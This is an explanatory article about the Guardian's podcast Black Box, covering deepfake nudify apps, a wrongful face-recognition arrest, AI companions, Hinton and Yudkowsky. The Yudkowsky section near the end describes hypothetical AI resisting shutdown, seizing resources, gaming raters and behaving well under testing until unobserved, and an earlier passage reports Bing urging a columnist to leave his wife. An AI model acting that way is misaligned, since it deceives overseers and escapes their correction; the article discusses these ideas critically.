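# Michael Safi on making Black Box, the Guardian's podcast about AI

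## Why the Guardian made Black Box

Black Box is a narrative podcast about artificial intelligence (AI) that the Guardian, a British newspaper, released in February and March 2024. Its subjects include a man Detroit police arrested for a crime he didn't commit, an isolated woman with an AI companion (a chatbot that serves as a friend or partner), and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists whose research led to today's AI. Michael Safi reported and presented the series, and followed it in September 2026 with Black Box: The Chatbots.

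Safi began at the Guardian as a reporter in Sydney, then became its South Asia correspondent in Delhi and an international correspondent in Beirut, according to the press release in Podnews' *Michael Safi and Nosheen Iqbal announced as new presenters*. The Guardian made Safi and Nosheen Iqbal lead presenters of its daily news podcast, Today in Focus, in July 2021 (date from Podnews' *Today in Focus*), and Safi was still hosting it when Black Box came out. Australia India Youth Dialogue's *Michael Safi* lists technology as one of his many interests in Delhi, alongside caste discrimination, the environment and the economy.

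### The series

The Guardian released a three-minute trailer on 15 February 2024, a prologue on 29 February, then an episode every Monday and Thursday from 4 March to 21 March. The series lasts just over four hours, excluding the trailer. The dates, titles and lengths below come from the episode list for the Guardian's *Black Box* (2024).

| Date (2024) | Title | Minutes | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
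| 29 February | The collision (prologue) | 13 | "Hannah", a pseudonym, and her companion Noah |
| 4 March | The connectionists | 39 | Geoffrey Hinton and the origins of the technology |
| 7 March | The hunt for ClothOff: the deepfake porn app | 46 | Safi's search for the people behind an app that makes fake nude images |
| 11 March | Repocalypse now | 35 | Eugenia Kuyda, creator of the AI companion app Replika |
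| 14 March | Bing and I | 42 | Lee Johnson, who turned to AI after his wife's cancer diagnosis, and Regina Barzilay, who built a system to detect cancer early |
| 18 March | The white mask | 36 | The arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit |
| 21 March | Shut it down? | 41 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of the dangers of AI for decades |

Accounts describe the series as having six or seven parts, depending on whether they count the prologue. The Guardian treated the prologue as "episode zero" and announced six parts in the launch notices that became InPublishing's *Guardian launches new podcast series* and Podcasting Today's *The Guardian launches podcast exploring collision between AI and us*. Church Times' *Podcast review* (2025) counted the prologue, which makes seven parts, with The connectionists as the second. The Guardian (2024) had itself promised "seven stories" in a note accompanying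 the prologue when it placed the episode in another of its podcast feeds on 2 March. Apple's page for the Guardian's *Black Box*, one of Apple's favourite podcasts of the year, shows eight episodes because it also counts the trailer.

Alex Atack produced the series, Nicola Alexandrou provided production support, and Joshua Kelly was the executive producer. Rudi Zygadlo wrote the music and designed the sound, and Max Sanderson, the Guardian's senior audio editor, supervised the music. Nicole Jackson, the paper's head of audio, commissioned the series.

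The Guardian had some reason to expect an audience for *Black Box*. Its previous narrative podcast, *Can I Tell You a Secret?*, had just led to a two-part Netflix documentary, and by the paper's own count its daily podcast, *Today in Focus*, had passed 250 million listens since late 2018. The *Today in Focus* feed repeated all seven parts of *Black Box* between 26 and 31 August 2024.

### The meaning of the title

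The title comes from a peculiarity of neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI. A neural network is made of many simple connected units and learns from examples instead of following written rules.

Small children can easily tell whether a photograph shows a cat. In On the Media's *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, the presenter Brooke Gladstone played clips from a 2015 talk by the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, in which children described pictures without trouble and Li said the most advanced computers still struggled to do so. This is difficult for computers partly because nobody can write down adequate rules. A rule based on pointed ears would include foxes and miss a cat with its head under a blanket.

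With a neural network, nobody has to write the rules. The photograph goes in as a long list of numbers recording the brightness of each dot. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its own weights, adds up the results and passes on the total, usually after another simple adjustment. For example, a unit with inputs of 0.5 and 0.2 and weights of 2 and −1 gets 0.8. Each layer of units feeds the next, and the last produces a score for "cat". The weights start out random, so the first scores are worthless. During training, a procedure compares the score for each picture with the right answer, calculates which way to shift each weight to reduce the error, and shifts them all slightly. After enough pictures, the network can accurately score photographs it wasn't trained on.

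Suppose the network scores a fox as a cat. An engineer who wants to know why can open the file and read every weight. But the file may hold millions of numbers, and no single one need represent an ear or a whisker, so reading them does not explain the mistake. Engineers call a system a black box when they can see its inputs and outputs but do not understand its inner workings. Neural networks are only partly black boxes, because researchers have learned to trace some of what happens inside them.

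On the Apple page for *Black Box* during its first run, the Guardian described AI as too complex for the people who made it, who "have no idea what it is thinking". That goes too far, because the creators know how they built and trained the network, and "thinking" assumes that AI thinks, which philosophers still dispute. The Guardian was more careful in the blurb for The connectionists, where it wrote that the inventors "don't truly understand how it works". That blurb also gives the podcast's title a second meaning. Hinton had set out to understand the brain, and the Guardian presented the story as a meeting of two black boxes, one human and one artificial.

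The title suits some episodes better than others. In the ClothOff episode, for instance, the main mystery is who runs the app, which the people running it could easily reveal.

### Safi's account of the reporting

In 2024, Safi commented publicly on the series as a whole only in a four-sentence launch statement and in the episodes' narration. RNZ's *Podcast Critic* (2024) was a critic's segment, and PodPod's *Today In Focus*, an interview with Safi and Iqbal, was about the daily podcast. The Guardian issued the launch statement to attract listeners, but it describes fairly specifically how the subject changed as the team worked, and parts of it can be checked against the finished series.

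Safi said the team began with the way intelligent machines "were already making an impact in the world". In early 2024 much public argument about AI concerned the future. Hinton had made headlines the year before by warning that AI systems might one day take over. Most of the events Safi's team covered, however, had already happened. Detroit police arrested Williams in January 2020, almost three years before the release of ChatGPT. Safi had spent six months looking for the people behind ClothOff by the time that episode came out, so he began the search in about September 2023. Only the last episode, on Yudkowsky, is mainly about what might still happen.

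Safi said that as the reporting went on, the team "kept finding ourselves drawn to the people" whose lives were becoming bound up with AI. Outsiders can't confirm that the series developed this way, and a story of discovery makes good publicity, but the form of the series is consistent with his account. The trailer features a young woman in Norway whose boyfriend forgets her overnight, a man under arrest in Detroit and a Spanish town where fake pictures of girls are circulating, and almost every episode centres on a named person. But many of these people make or study AI for a living. Hinton, Kuyda and Barzilay are all builders, and Yudkowsky is a professional critic. Going by the Guardian's summaries, Hannah, Johnson and Williams are the only central figures who simply encountered AI in their own lives. The series is therefore about people, as Safi said, but less about ordinary users than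 his statement might suggest.

Safi then concluded more broadly that the series was about "what it means to be human" at a time when machines are gaining the power to comfort people, cure diseases, fight wars and automate work. ("Except making podcasts!", Safi added.) The list reads more as a description of the period than of the series, because the episodes cover it unevenly. Comfort is well represented by Hannah, Replika and Johnson's conversations with Microsoft's Bing. Medicine gets half an episode, and Barzilay's system detects cancer rather than curing it. War and the automation of work do not appear in any of the episode summaries. Two of the six numbered episodes, including the longest, deal with faked images and false accusation, which are not on Safi's list.

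The statement ends by calling Black Box "a snapshot of the first moments when everything started to change". "Snapshot" is a modest description, since snapshots date. "First moments" is harder to defend. Hinton's research goes back decades, and when Safi returned to the subject, the blurbs for the Guardian's *Black Box* (2026) traced the odd effect of chatbots on people to the first one ever made, which dates from the 1960s. The number of people AI had begun to reach was new in 2024, though. If the phrase refers to that growth, it has held up well, since by September 2026 the Guardian was writing of more than a billion people talking to chatbots.

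### The last generation to remember

Safi opens the series with the same idea of a threshold, in a line Fiona McCann quoted in her Irish Times review of *Black Box*: "we're the last generation who's going to remember life before machines could learn". McCann found it foreboding, and "last generation" does sound ominous in a series that ends with Yudkowsky asking whether to shut AI down.

Safi's sentence, however, is about memory. People alive in 2024 can remember a world without learning machines, and people born later will have to be told about it, much as nobody now remembers life before electric light. This could be true whether the future is very good or very bad. In it, Safi neither predicts that machines will take over nor says whether a machine that learns also understands anything.

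The line about being the last people to remember life before machines could learn is historically loose, because machines could learn in a limited way in the 1950s. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated the perceptron, an early neural network, in 1958, and a year later Arthur Samuel of IBM described a program that got better at draughts by playing. Taken strictly, the last people to remember life before machines could learn were already in their seventies when the podcast came out. The line works only if "could learn" means learning well enough to matter in everyday life, and there is no agreed date for that. McCann's landmark is 2016, when a program beat a champion at the board game Go, but for most people the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is probably a better one. Safi's generation remembers life before either date, so the claim is sound enough in that weaker sense.

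### Nicole Jackson's version

Jackson, who commissioned the series, also made a statement for the launch, which InPublishing printed directly after Safi's. The two agree that AI will bring both good and harm, but they differ on what the stories are for. Safi described a team that started with machines and ended up with people. Jackson said the stories "illustrate the ways in which this new intelligence is going to change everything", so the technology remains the subject and the people serve as examples of its effects. Safi also described a change that has already started, while Jackson described one that is mostly still to come.

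The more interesting difference is over who is responsible. In Safi's sentence the machines "are gaining the power" to do things, as if the power came to them by itself. Jackson said the podcast keeps returning to the question of what will happen to everyone's lives "as we give more and more power to AI". Someone who gives power away could instead keep it or attach conditions. Five episodes in, McCann had come to a view closer to Jackson's, that the villains seemed to be the humans who abuse the machines, cut corners with them and use them to excuse human failures.

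Jackson's wording fits the Detroit case well. A computer produced a tip, but police officers decided to act on it, and a department had earlier decided that they could. It fits Hannah's story less well, because she gave a machine no authority over anyone. In the Guardian's summary, she found a companion who changed her life for the better, but she also had concerns about the companion. Safi's question about what it means to be human is more useful for a story like hers.

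## Deepfakes and a false arrest: what the reporting taught the team

Other people used AI on Robert Williams, the man Detroit police arrested, and on the schoolgirls of Almendralejo, a town in south-western Spain. Neither Williams nor the girls chose to use it. Safi tells Williams's story in The white mask and the girls' story in the ClothOff episode.

### The pictures in Almendralejo

In September 2023, fake nude images of local girls began to circulate in a WhatsApp group in Almendralejo. Some also received demands for money to stop the pictures spreading, according to Newstex's *Guardian shows how AI already reshapes private lives*, a summary of the podcast. The radio station New Jersey 101.5 reported that lawyers in a later American case put the number of victims in Almendralejo at 21, aged 11 to 17. In July 2024, a youth court in nearby Badajoz gave 15 schoolchildren a year's probation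 for their part in it.

The images were deepfakes, realistic AI-made images of something that did not happen, and they came from an app called ClothOff. A user uploads a photograph of a clothed person and within seconds gets back a picture of the same person apparently naked. The software has learned from many images what bodies tend to look like. It keeps the real face and fills the covered area with an invented body that matches the pose and light. The picture doesn't show the girl's actual body, but anyone who knows her can recognize her.

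### Six months looking for the makers

The makers of ClothOff had worked hard to stay hidden. According to Newstex, when the Guardian sent them questions, they replied in voice notes with disguised voices. They said they meant the app to help people feel less embarrassed about nudity, and that blaming them for the harm would be like blaming Gmail, which people can use to write to a grandmother or to run a phishing campaign.

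The comparison is weak. Most people who send email harm no one, and Google does not advertise Gmail as a tool for fraud. ClothOff's makers advertised it with the line "Undress anybody, undress girls for free". Some customers may have uploaded only pictures of themselves, but the advertisement promoted undressing other people.

The Guardian's team eventually reached one of the people it believed to be behind the app, who was reluctant to speak. According to Indicator, a publication about digital deception, the Guardian's investigation linked ClothOff to two siblings in Minsk, Belarus, named Alaiksandr Babichau and Dasha Babicheva. Lawyers for a New Jersey teenager later alleged in a complaint that both developed the app and oversee its operations. This is an allegation, not a court's finding, and it may not independently confirm the Guardian's reporting, because the lawyers may have relied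 on that reporting.

Bellingcat, a group that investigates mainly through public records, compared ClothOff with three similar services in *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024), published two weeks before the Guardian's episode. Its reporters found near-identical web pages, addresses that redirected from one brand to another, and a single server that hosted 35 domains with names such as "Clothoff" and "Undress". They then followed the payments. Most payment companies ban this trade, and ClothOff got round the bans partly by disguising its sales as sales of video-game content.

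One of the accounts receiving the money nominally belonged to a Delaware company whose chief executive was a Russian entrepreneur living in Valencia. Bellingcat wrote that he may be behind the network, and he did not reply to its questions. Bellingcat also found an online interview with ClothOff's supposed chief executive, whose portrait appeared to be AI-generated. The interview site's owner said ClothOff had supplied the photograph and his staff had done the interview by email.

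The two investigations therefore led to different people. Both could be right, since the people who write an app's software may not be the ones who collect its income.

In her launch statement in InPublishing, Nicole Jackson promised a hunt for "Russian coders who are using AI to wreak havoc around the world". That poorly describes two siblings in Minsk. Bellingcat did trace links to Russians, but through payment companies rather than programming. Jackson may have meant someone else in the Guardian's reporting, but the phrase is too loose to summarise what the investigation found.

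### Can anyone still sort fact from fiction?

The Guardian ends its blurb for *The hunt for ClothOff* by saying that the search for who runs the app left Safi with a bigger question: "is AI going to make it impossible to sort fact from fiction?" The wording comes from the publicity, though the idea may well have been Safi's.

Almendralejo is not good evidence for this worry, because the harm to the girls did not depend on anyone being fooled. Their schoolmates could know a picture was fake and still pass it round. *What is image-based sexualized violence?*, from the German internet-safety service klicksafe, classes making or sharing such images without permission as sexualised violence "whether fake or not". AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat* describes Julie, a 31-year-old journalist in Rio de Janeiro who was targeted with many fake nudes. She knows the pictures are false, but when she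 gets into a lift full of men, she still wonders whether they have seen the pictures and whether one of the men made them.

A clear label would prevent most of the harm if the main harm were deception. ClothOff marks its pictures with the word "Fake", but *The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks ClothOff* (Liguori and Ciapparelli, 2025) reports that the authority found the mark barely visible and easy to remove. A bolder mark would help against blackmail, since a threat to send a picture to someone's grandparents is worse if they would believe it, but it would not help much in a classroom where everyone already knows the picture is fake.

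The hunt for the makers is better evidence for the worry than the pictures are. The Guardian was working from disguised voices, and Bellingcat from a chief executive whose face probably belonged to nobody. Bellingcat made progress by checking things that are harder to invent than a face, such as a server's hosting history and the shareholders of a company in New Zealand. AI has made it much less safe to judge a picture or a voice by looking or listening, but people can still check where it came from. Those checks can take too long to be useful, since Safi's search took six months and a head teacher may have to decide what to do about a picture within days.

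Easily made fakes also help people deny something real, because someone caught in a genuine recording can now say that a computer made it. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call this the liar's dividend. It is probably a more serious threat to evidence than the fakes themselves, though it played no obvious part in Almendralejo.

### What has happened to ClothOff since

Lawyers and regulators have since had the same difficulty as Safi in finding someone who will answer. The New Jersey teenager says a classmate used ClothOff in 2023 to turn an Instagram photograph of her at the beach into a nude. Her lawyer, Shane Vogt, first sued over the use of the app, partly to find out what had happened, but told Indicator that people in such cases invoke their right not to incriminate themselves. In October 2025, with help from a Yale Law School clinic, she sued the company behind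 the app, AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd of the British Virgin Islands. Her lawyers also allege that several rival apps run on ClothOff's software. If so, closing ClothOff would affect those apps too.

ClothOff told Fox News that it was "technically impossible" to make child sexual abuse material with its service, and that it blocks attempts to generate images of minors or of people who have not consented. But Liguori and Ciapparelli write that the Italian authority, in an urgent order against the company on 1 October 2025, had concluded that ClothOff had no effective measures to keep children from using the service or to stop users uploading photographs of children. The order immediately restricted the company's handling of Italian users' data. In 2026, the New Jersey family was still asking a court to remove the site from the internet.

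San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, has got further against other sites. In August 2024, Chiu sued the operators of 16 of them. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the case would be difficult because so many defendants were abroad. But if they ignored the suit, Pfefferkorn said, the city might win by default and obtain orders against the companies that supply their web addresses, hosting and payments. The first judgment came by agreement rather than by default, with Briver LLC accepting a permanent ban on running such sites and a $100,000 penalty (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*, 2025).

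In an interview for *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026), Chiu said eleven sites had gone offline by February 2026, at least in California. He also expected default judgments against three more defendants. One of them is Itai Tech, which Bellingcat had found listed as the owner on older versions of three ClothOff sites, so the case may yet reach part of that network.

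The apps have kept finding customers through large, respectable companies. ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) counted over 600 identical advertisements for such tools on Facebook and Instagram in Britain between April and July 2025, although their owner, Meta, had committed not to promote them. ISD's researchers could still find the apps easily in Apple's and Google's stores in March 2026, but by June the same searches no longer brought them up. San Francisco still sent both companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps in July, according to *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action against 'nudify' apps* (Tate, 2026).

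Most of the new laws target the people who make or post the images. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including faked ones, and New Jersey has also banned making the fakes. Minnesota's law targets the tools used to make them, and Elon Musk's side challenged it in court. In Masnick and Moody's *nudification*, a collection of posts on the blog Techdirt, Mike Masnick argues that the Minnesota law violates the right to free speech. The law covers images that show as little as an inner thigh, and it applies even when the person pictured has agreed. By early September 2026, however, a judge had ruled against Musk's side, partly because it had waited almost three months to sue.

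Even so, the abuse remains common. Mantzarlis cites a survey for UNICEF, the UN children's agency, that put the number of children targeted by such deepfakes at 1.2 million across 11 countries.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Williams, a Black man from the suburb of Farmington Hills, on suspicion of stealing watches from a Shinola shop in the city, and held him for more than a day. Williams says he had nothing to do with it. He told Michigan Public (2020) that the only evidence police had was a face-recognition match between his old driving-licence photograph and grainy footage of the thief. He says he and the thief have little in common except that both are large Black men.

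Face-recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers. It uses a neural network trained on many photographs to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. To find a suspect, the software converts a still from the footage into a list and ranks the photographs in a database by how closely their lists match it. Somebody always comes top, even if the thief is not in the database. Larger databases also produce more false matches. If the software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million, a search of ten million licence photographs will wrongly match about ten innocent people.

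Biased training data makes these mistakes more common for some groups than for others. A network trained mostly on white faces learns little about how Black men's faces differ, so its lists for different Black men lie closer together and more strangers look like a match. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms and found that many produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Black and Asian faces as for white ones. The title of Safi's episode probably alludes to the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, who found that face-detection software missed her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask.

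The Marshall Project (2023), a news organisation that covers criminal justice, notes an opposing view that the technology is improving quickly and concern about race may be overblown. The best algorithms have improved a great deal, but they are also better at finding lookalikes, and larger databases contain more of them.

Several people still have to act on a match before it leads to an arrest. In Williams's case, the state police ran the search and sent Detroit a report marked as an investigative lead only. Detroit police then put Williams's licence photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor, who had watched the footage but had not seen the theft. The contractor picked Williams, but this added little independent evidence. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the footage, and the contractor noticed the same resemblance when comparing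 him with that footage.

Like Williams, Michael Oliver was wrongly accused. Detroit police charged him with larceny in 2019. CBS News' *Wrongful arrest exposes racial bias in facial recognition technology* reports that he saw the evidence, a single frame from a video, at a hearing months later. Police arrested Porcha Woodruff while she was getting her children ready for school. She was the third Black Detroiter wrongfully arrested in this way, according to WDET's *How facial recognition software in criminal investigations can harm communities of color*. Detroit's police chief called Woodruff's lawsuit "very concerning".

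In another case, Randal Reid spent six days in jail after a false face recognition match. The Marshall Project found that none of the papers behind his arrest, including the warrant, mentioned it. The judge who signed the warrant could therefore hardly have questioned the use of face recognition.

### Are the villains human?

The Detroit evidence largely supports Fiona McCann's suspicion, in The Irish Times, that the villains are the people who misuse machines. Officers had a report stating that the match was only a lead, and they could have checked where Williams was on the day of the theft. But even if every officer were careful, the software would still have a higher error rate for Black faces, and police would still go to the homes of more innocent Black people because of it. McCann allows for some of this by adding that the machines "are learning from us". The bias then comes from people,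 but an officer using the software can't correct it.

ClothOff fits that reading less well. The schoolchildren who made the pictures did wrong, and so did whoever demanded money, but they were not misusing the app, which did what its makers had advertised. McCann's sentence still holds if "misuse" includes building the app, since its makers are human too. But then the sentence no longer distinguishes bad users from a blameless tool, as the makers wanted to do by citing Gmail.

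The difference affects which rules can prevent the harm. In 2024 Detroit paid Williams $300,000 to settle his lawsuit and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone on a face-recognition match alone, or on a match followed only by a line-up. That rule would have spared Williams even with the same flawed software, but only a rule against using ClothOff on the girls in Almendralejo at all would have spared them.

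## Comfort, medicine and catastrophe: the hopes and fears in the 2024 series

Unlike Robert Williams and the girls of Almendralejo, Hannah chose to use AI. She is the isolated woman in the prologue, and Noah is the companion app she talked to. In Newstex's retelling, Noah was charming and attentive, and eventually wrote that he wanted a relationship with her. Hannah felt as loved and respected as she might have with a human partner, but she also had concerns, according to the Guardian's summary.

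The app brought up the relationship, which is a reasonable concern. Unlike a person who declares love, an app doesn't risk rejection, and the company behind it may earn more from a user who falls in love. Mozilla Foundation's *Replika*, a consumer guide to one of the best-known companion apps, reports that paying users could unlock sexual chat, and that some complained of replies that came on too strong or turned abusive. Noah may have run on a different app, but any company that sells companionship has a reason to encourage attachment.

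Hannah's good experience seems to be common. Most of the companion users interviewed for Scientific American's *AI Chatbots and the Humans Who Love Them* gave glowing reviews. But people who dislike a companion soon stop using it, so reporters are less likely to meet them. Cathy Fang and colleagues' *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025) followed 981 people who used a chatbot for four weeks. The heaviest users ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. The participants chose how long to chat, though, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

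openDemocracy's *The Illusion of Neutral Technology* (2026), a podcast interview with Kate Devlin of King's College London, opens by asking whether people are losing their grip on human connection or finding new ways to cope. Both could be true of Hannah. Noah may have made isolation easier to bear and also given her less reason to end it.

### Repocalypse now

Eugenia Kuyda created Replika after her friend Roman Mazurenko died in a road accident in 2015. She built a chatbot from his old text messages. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*, she said that the technology was rudimentary but the product was "really about human vulnerabilities". According to the blurb for The Guardian's *Repocalypse now* (2024), she had no idea people would download Replika millions of times, and the results were "more powerful than she could ever have predicted",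 as was the backlash.

This is probably also the episode with the Norwegian woman from the trailer, whose boyfriend, as Podcasting Today put it, "forgets who she is, overnight". The title combines "Replika" and "apocalypse", and Replika's users went through something like this in February 2023. However, the Guardian's blurb mentions neither Norway nor forgetting.

This kind of boyfriend can forget someone even if nobody deletes anything. The neural network that writes the replies normally keeps nothing from one message to the next. When a user writes, "Did you like the lake?", the app looks up its saved notes about her, which may include "We talked about the lake on Sunday". It sends the network those notes, a description of the boyfriend's character, the latest messages and her question, and the network continues the text with a reply in character.

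If an update breaks the look-up, the network doesn't receive the note about the lake, so its reply is a guess. If the company switches to a new network, the notes may survive, but the replies will have a different tone. A stricter filter may replace an affectionate reply with a polite request to change the subject. The user sees the same name and face but can't tell whether the company has erased her history or stopped using it.

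In February 2023 Replika's makers switched off sexual chat, partly in response to the complaints about aggressive replies. The Italian authority that later acted against ClothOff had just ordered the company to stop handling Italian users' data because it did too little to keep children off the app. Some subscribers were heartbroken, according to the Mozilla Foundation, and Replika restored the feature for existing users only. Julian De Freitas and colleagues, in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), compared posts on a Replika forum from before and after the change. The later posts were more negative, and many users mourned as if their companion had become someone else.

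The same thing has since happened on a larger scale. In *Saving My AI Boyfriend*, Lily O'Farrell describes a "mass AI breakup" on the day before Valentine's Day in 2026, when OpenAI moved ChatGPT's users to a new model. ChatGPT no longer said "I love you", and it pushed back against intimacy. O'Farrell asks whether a company can ethically create an addictive product and then cut people off overnight. The question is fair, but keeping the old model would not have been clearly kinder, since the warmth that comforted some users may have harmed others. Masters of Scale's *Replika is building your next friend* also discusses safety updates that change a personality users love. A company could at least warn people in advance and avoid selling something as a lasting relationship when it expects to replace the software within a year or two.

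### Bing and I

Lee Johnson, who lives in Montana, turned to Microsoft's Bing after his wife, Yokie, learned she had stage-four cancer. The couple were Buddhists and wanted to know how Yokie could ensure her rebirth. In Newstex's account, the medical staff were helpful and hardworking but could not offer spiritual support. Bing offered to find the information and expressed concern about Johnson's mental health. According to Fiona McCann in The Irish Times, Bing was the first to ask Johnson how he was doing. Its eventual answers reassured them both.

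Bing could have asked the question without being concerned. A chatbot learns to continue text from an enormous amount of human writing, in which people usually respond sympathetically to a man whose wife is dying. Its makers then train it further to give replies that human raters prefer, and raters tend to prefer considerate ones. Johnson could still benefit from being asked, because the question gave him a chance to talk about himself when everyone's attention was, understandably, on Yokie.

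McCann, the Church Times reviewer, sees the story as one of human failure as much as relief. McCann, who holds an office in which people expect wise guidance, notes that a chatbot is available at all hours with "simulated infinite patience", and wonders whether AI has become "a pop-up priest". A priest may be busy or asleep, but he can notice that someone has stopped eating, he may say unwelcome things, and he is answerable for bad advice. A chatbot that aims to reassure could tell a couple whatever they hope to hear about rebirth, and the same tendency to agree matters far more in the delusions that Safi investigated in 2026.

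In February 2023, however, Bing told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. In response, Microsoft limited the length of conversations. Johnson's experience is good evidence that a chatbot can comfort someone in his position, but it is little help in judging how reliably chatbots do so.

When Today in Focus repeated "Bing and I" in August 2024, Safi introduced it as a contrast to the usual bad news about AI. The episode does contrast with that news, and with the rest of his series. The Guardian went further in its blurb, saying that AI "already is" making the world better. The stronger evidence for this comes from the other half of the episode.

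### Finding cancer early

Regina Barzilay, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began working on cancer after having it herself. Community Jameel, which funds the MIT clinic where she leads work on AI, identifies her system as Mirai. Mirai estimates the risk that a woman will develop breast cancer. The Guardian says it can "detect the disease years before a human", but estimating risk is different from finding a tumour that is already there.

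Barzilay's team trained Mirai on more than 200,000 breast X-rays from Massachusetts General Hospital. They knew whether doctors had found cancer in the years after each X-ray. The network could use these outcomes to learn patterns too faint or complicated for a radiologist to describe. Given a new X-ray, it estimates the woman's risk of breast cancer for each of the next five years.

Adam Yala, Barzilay and colleagues then tested Mirai at seven hospitals in five countries, in *Multi-Institutional Validation of a Mammography-Based Breast Cancer Risk Model* (2021). Roughly speaking, they measured how often Mirai gave the higher risk score to whichever of two women developed cancer sooner. It did so for between 75% and 84% of pairs, depending on the hospital, compared with the 50% expected by chance. That is useful for deciding who should have extra scans, but many women with high scores will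 never develop the disease.

A good forecast saves a life only if doctors act on it and earlier treatment works better. The evidence that AI benefits patients is stronger for reading current scans than for forecasting. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists working with AI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists working without it. Final results in 2026 showed about 12% fewer cancers appearing between screenings in the AI group, although that difference could have been due to chance. The AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

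Doctors can test Mirai without knowing why it gives a particular woman a high score, by comparing its forecasts with what happened to thousands of patients. This makes a black box acceptable in medicine as long as its mistakes are visible and someone can correct them. Geoffrey Hinton and Eliezer Yudkowsky worry about machines whose mistakes people could neither see nor correct.

### Why a joke alarmed Geoffrey Hinton

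Hinton spent decades trying to understand the brain by building simplified versions of it. He assumed that these artificial networks were still far behind the brain, and that making them more like it would make them better. He changed his mind partly because of PaLM, a language model that Google, then his employer, announced in 2022.

Google's researchers gave PaLM a joke in which the company hires an eloquent whale for the team behind its TPU chips, and the whale shows the team how to communicate between two pods. PaLM explained that a pod can be a group of whales or a group of TPUs, and that the joke depends on confusing the two. Hinton had long regarded the ability to explain why a joke is funny as a sign of real understanding, and he had expected machines to take much longer to develop it.

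A pun about pods is a fairly easy test. The researchers gave PaLM two worked examples first, and they chose which results to publish. But they wrote the jokes themselves, so PaLM could not just have copied an explanation from the internet. It had to connect two meanings of a word to a new situation. Whether that counts as understanding depends partly on the definition, and Hinton's alarm doesn't require an answer.

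Comparing PaLM with a brain frightened Hinton. PaLM had 540 billion weights, whereas a human brain has about 100 trillion connections, nearly 200 times as many. Yet such models hold far more general knowledge than any one person. Hinton concluded that their method of learning might be better than the brain's.

Digital networks can also share what they learn. A thousand copies of a network can each train on different books and then average the changes to their weights, so that every copy learns something from all the books. People can only share what they have read by talking or writing about it, which is much slower. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger. His comparison is rough, since a connection in the brain is not the same as a weight, and the models need far more text than a child hears. But it undermines the comforting assumption that machines must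 work like brains to outperform them.

### Yudkowsky's case for shutting AI down

Yudkowsky, the subject of "Shut it down?", reached a much more drastic conclusion. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California and had made most of his argument long before ChatGPT, for instance in MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), a podcast transcript. With his later views on timing added, it runs roughly like this:

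1. People can build machines much more intelligent than themselves.
2. A very intelligent machine need not care about people, because intelligence is useful for almost any goal.
3. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources and without anyone switching the machine off, so the machine would have reason to seize resources and resist being switched off.
4. Developers do not know how to give a machine the goals they intend.
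5. A machine that could overpower humanity would leave no second chance to get this right.
6. Nobody will solve the problem within a few years, and competing companies will not wait.

He concludes that governments must stop the development of more powerful AI everywhere. In an essay for Time in March 2023, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and said countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

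In this argument, a machine could kill people without hating them. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport quotes Yudkowsky's comparison with builders who put a skyscraper on top of an ant heap without trying to kill the ants. Newport finds sloppy thinking and hyperbole in the argument and objects that Yudkowsky takes the arrival of such machines for granted. That objection is weaker than it was in 2024 because models have improved so much since Safi's episode.

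The claim that developers can't control a machine's goals is more disputable. Training rewards behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. A chatbot that raters reward for honest-sounding answers may become honest, or it may become good at satisfying raters, and raters can't tell the difference when they can't spot a lie. Yudkowsky often points to evolution, which selected people for having descendants, yet people use contraception. Critics answer that developers have much more control than evolution did, because developers can inspect a network, test it in thousands of situations and retrain it. Yudkowsky replies that a clever enough machine would behave well in tests until it no longer had to.

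Even someone who finds each step plausible can doubt the conclusion. If each of the six steps has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true is about 26%. At 50% each, it falls below 2%. Yudkowsky thinks the individual steps are close to certain, and that the optimists are the ones who need many things to go right. But even a 26% chance of human extinction would justify very costly precautions, if a halt would prevent it.

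A halt would not have to end all the good that Safi found. Yudkowsky has said he would exempt AI that is only for biology and was not trained on internet text. Mirai, which was trained on X-rays, would seem to qualify, but better successors to the chatbot that comforted Lee Johnson would not.

### Do AI's creators really have "no idea"?

Yudkowsky's argument would be weaker if developers could read a machine's goals directly. The Guardian's claim that AI's creators "have no idea what it is thinking" was already an exaggeration in 2024, and researchers have learned more since.

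In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced some of the steps inside one of its Claude models. They built a more readable stand-in for the network, with parts that often correspond to recognisable ideas, and followed how those parts affect one another. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, parts representing Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced the Texas activity with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it had used the idea of Texas to reach "Austin".

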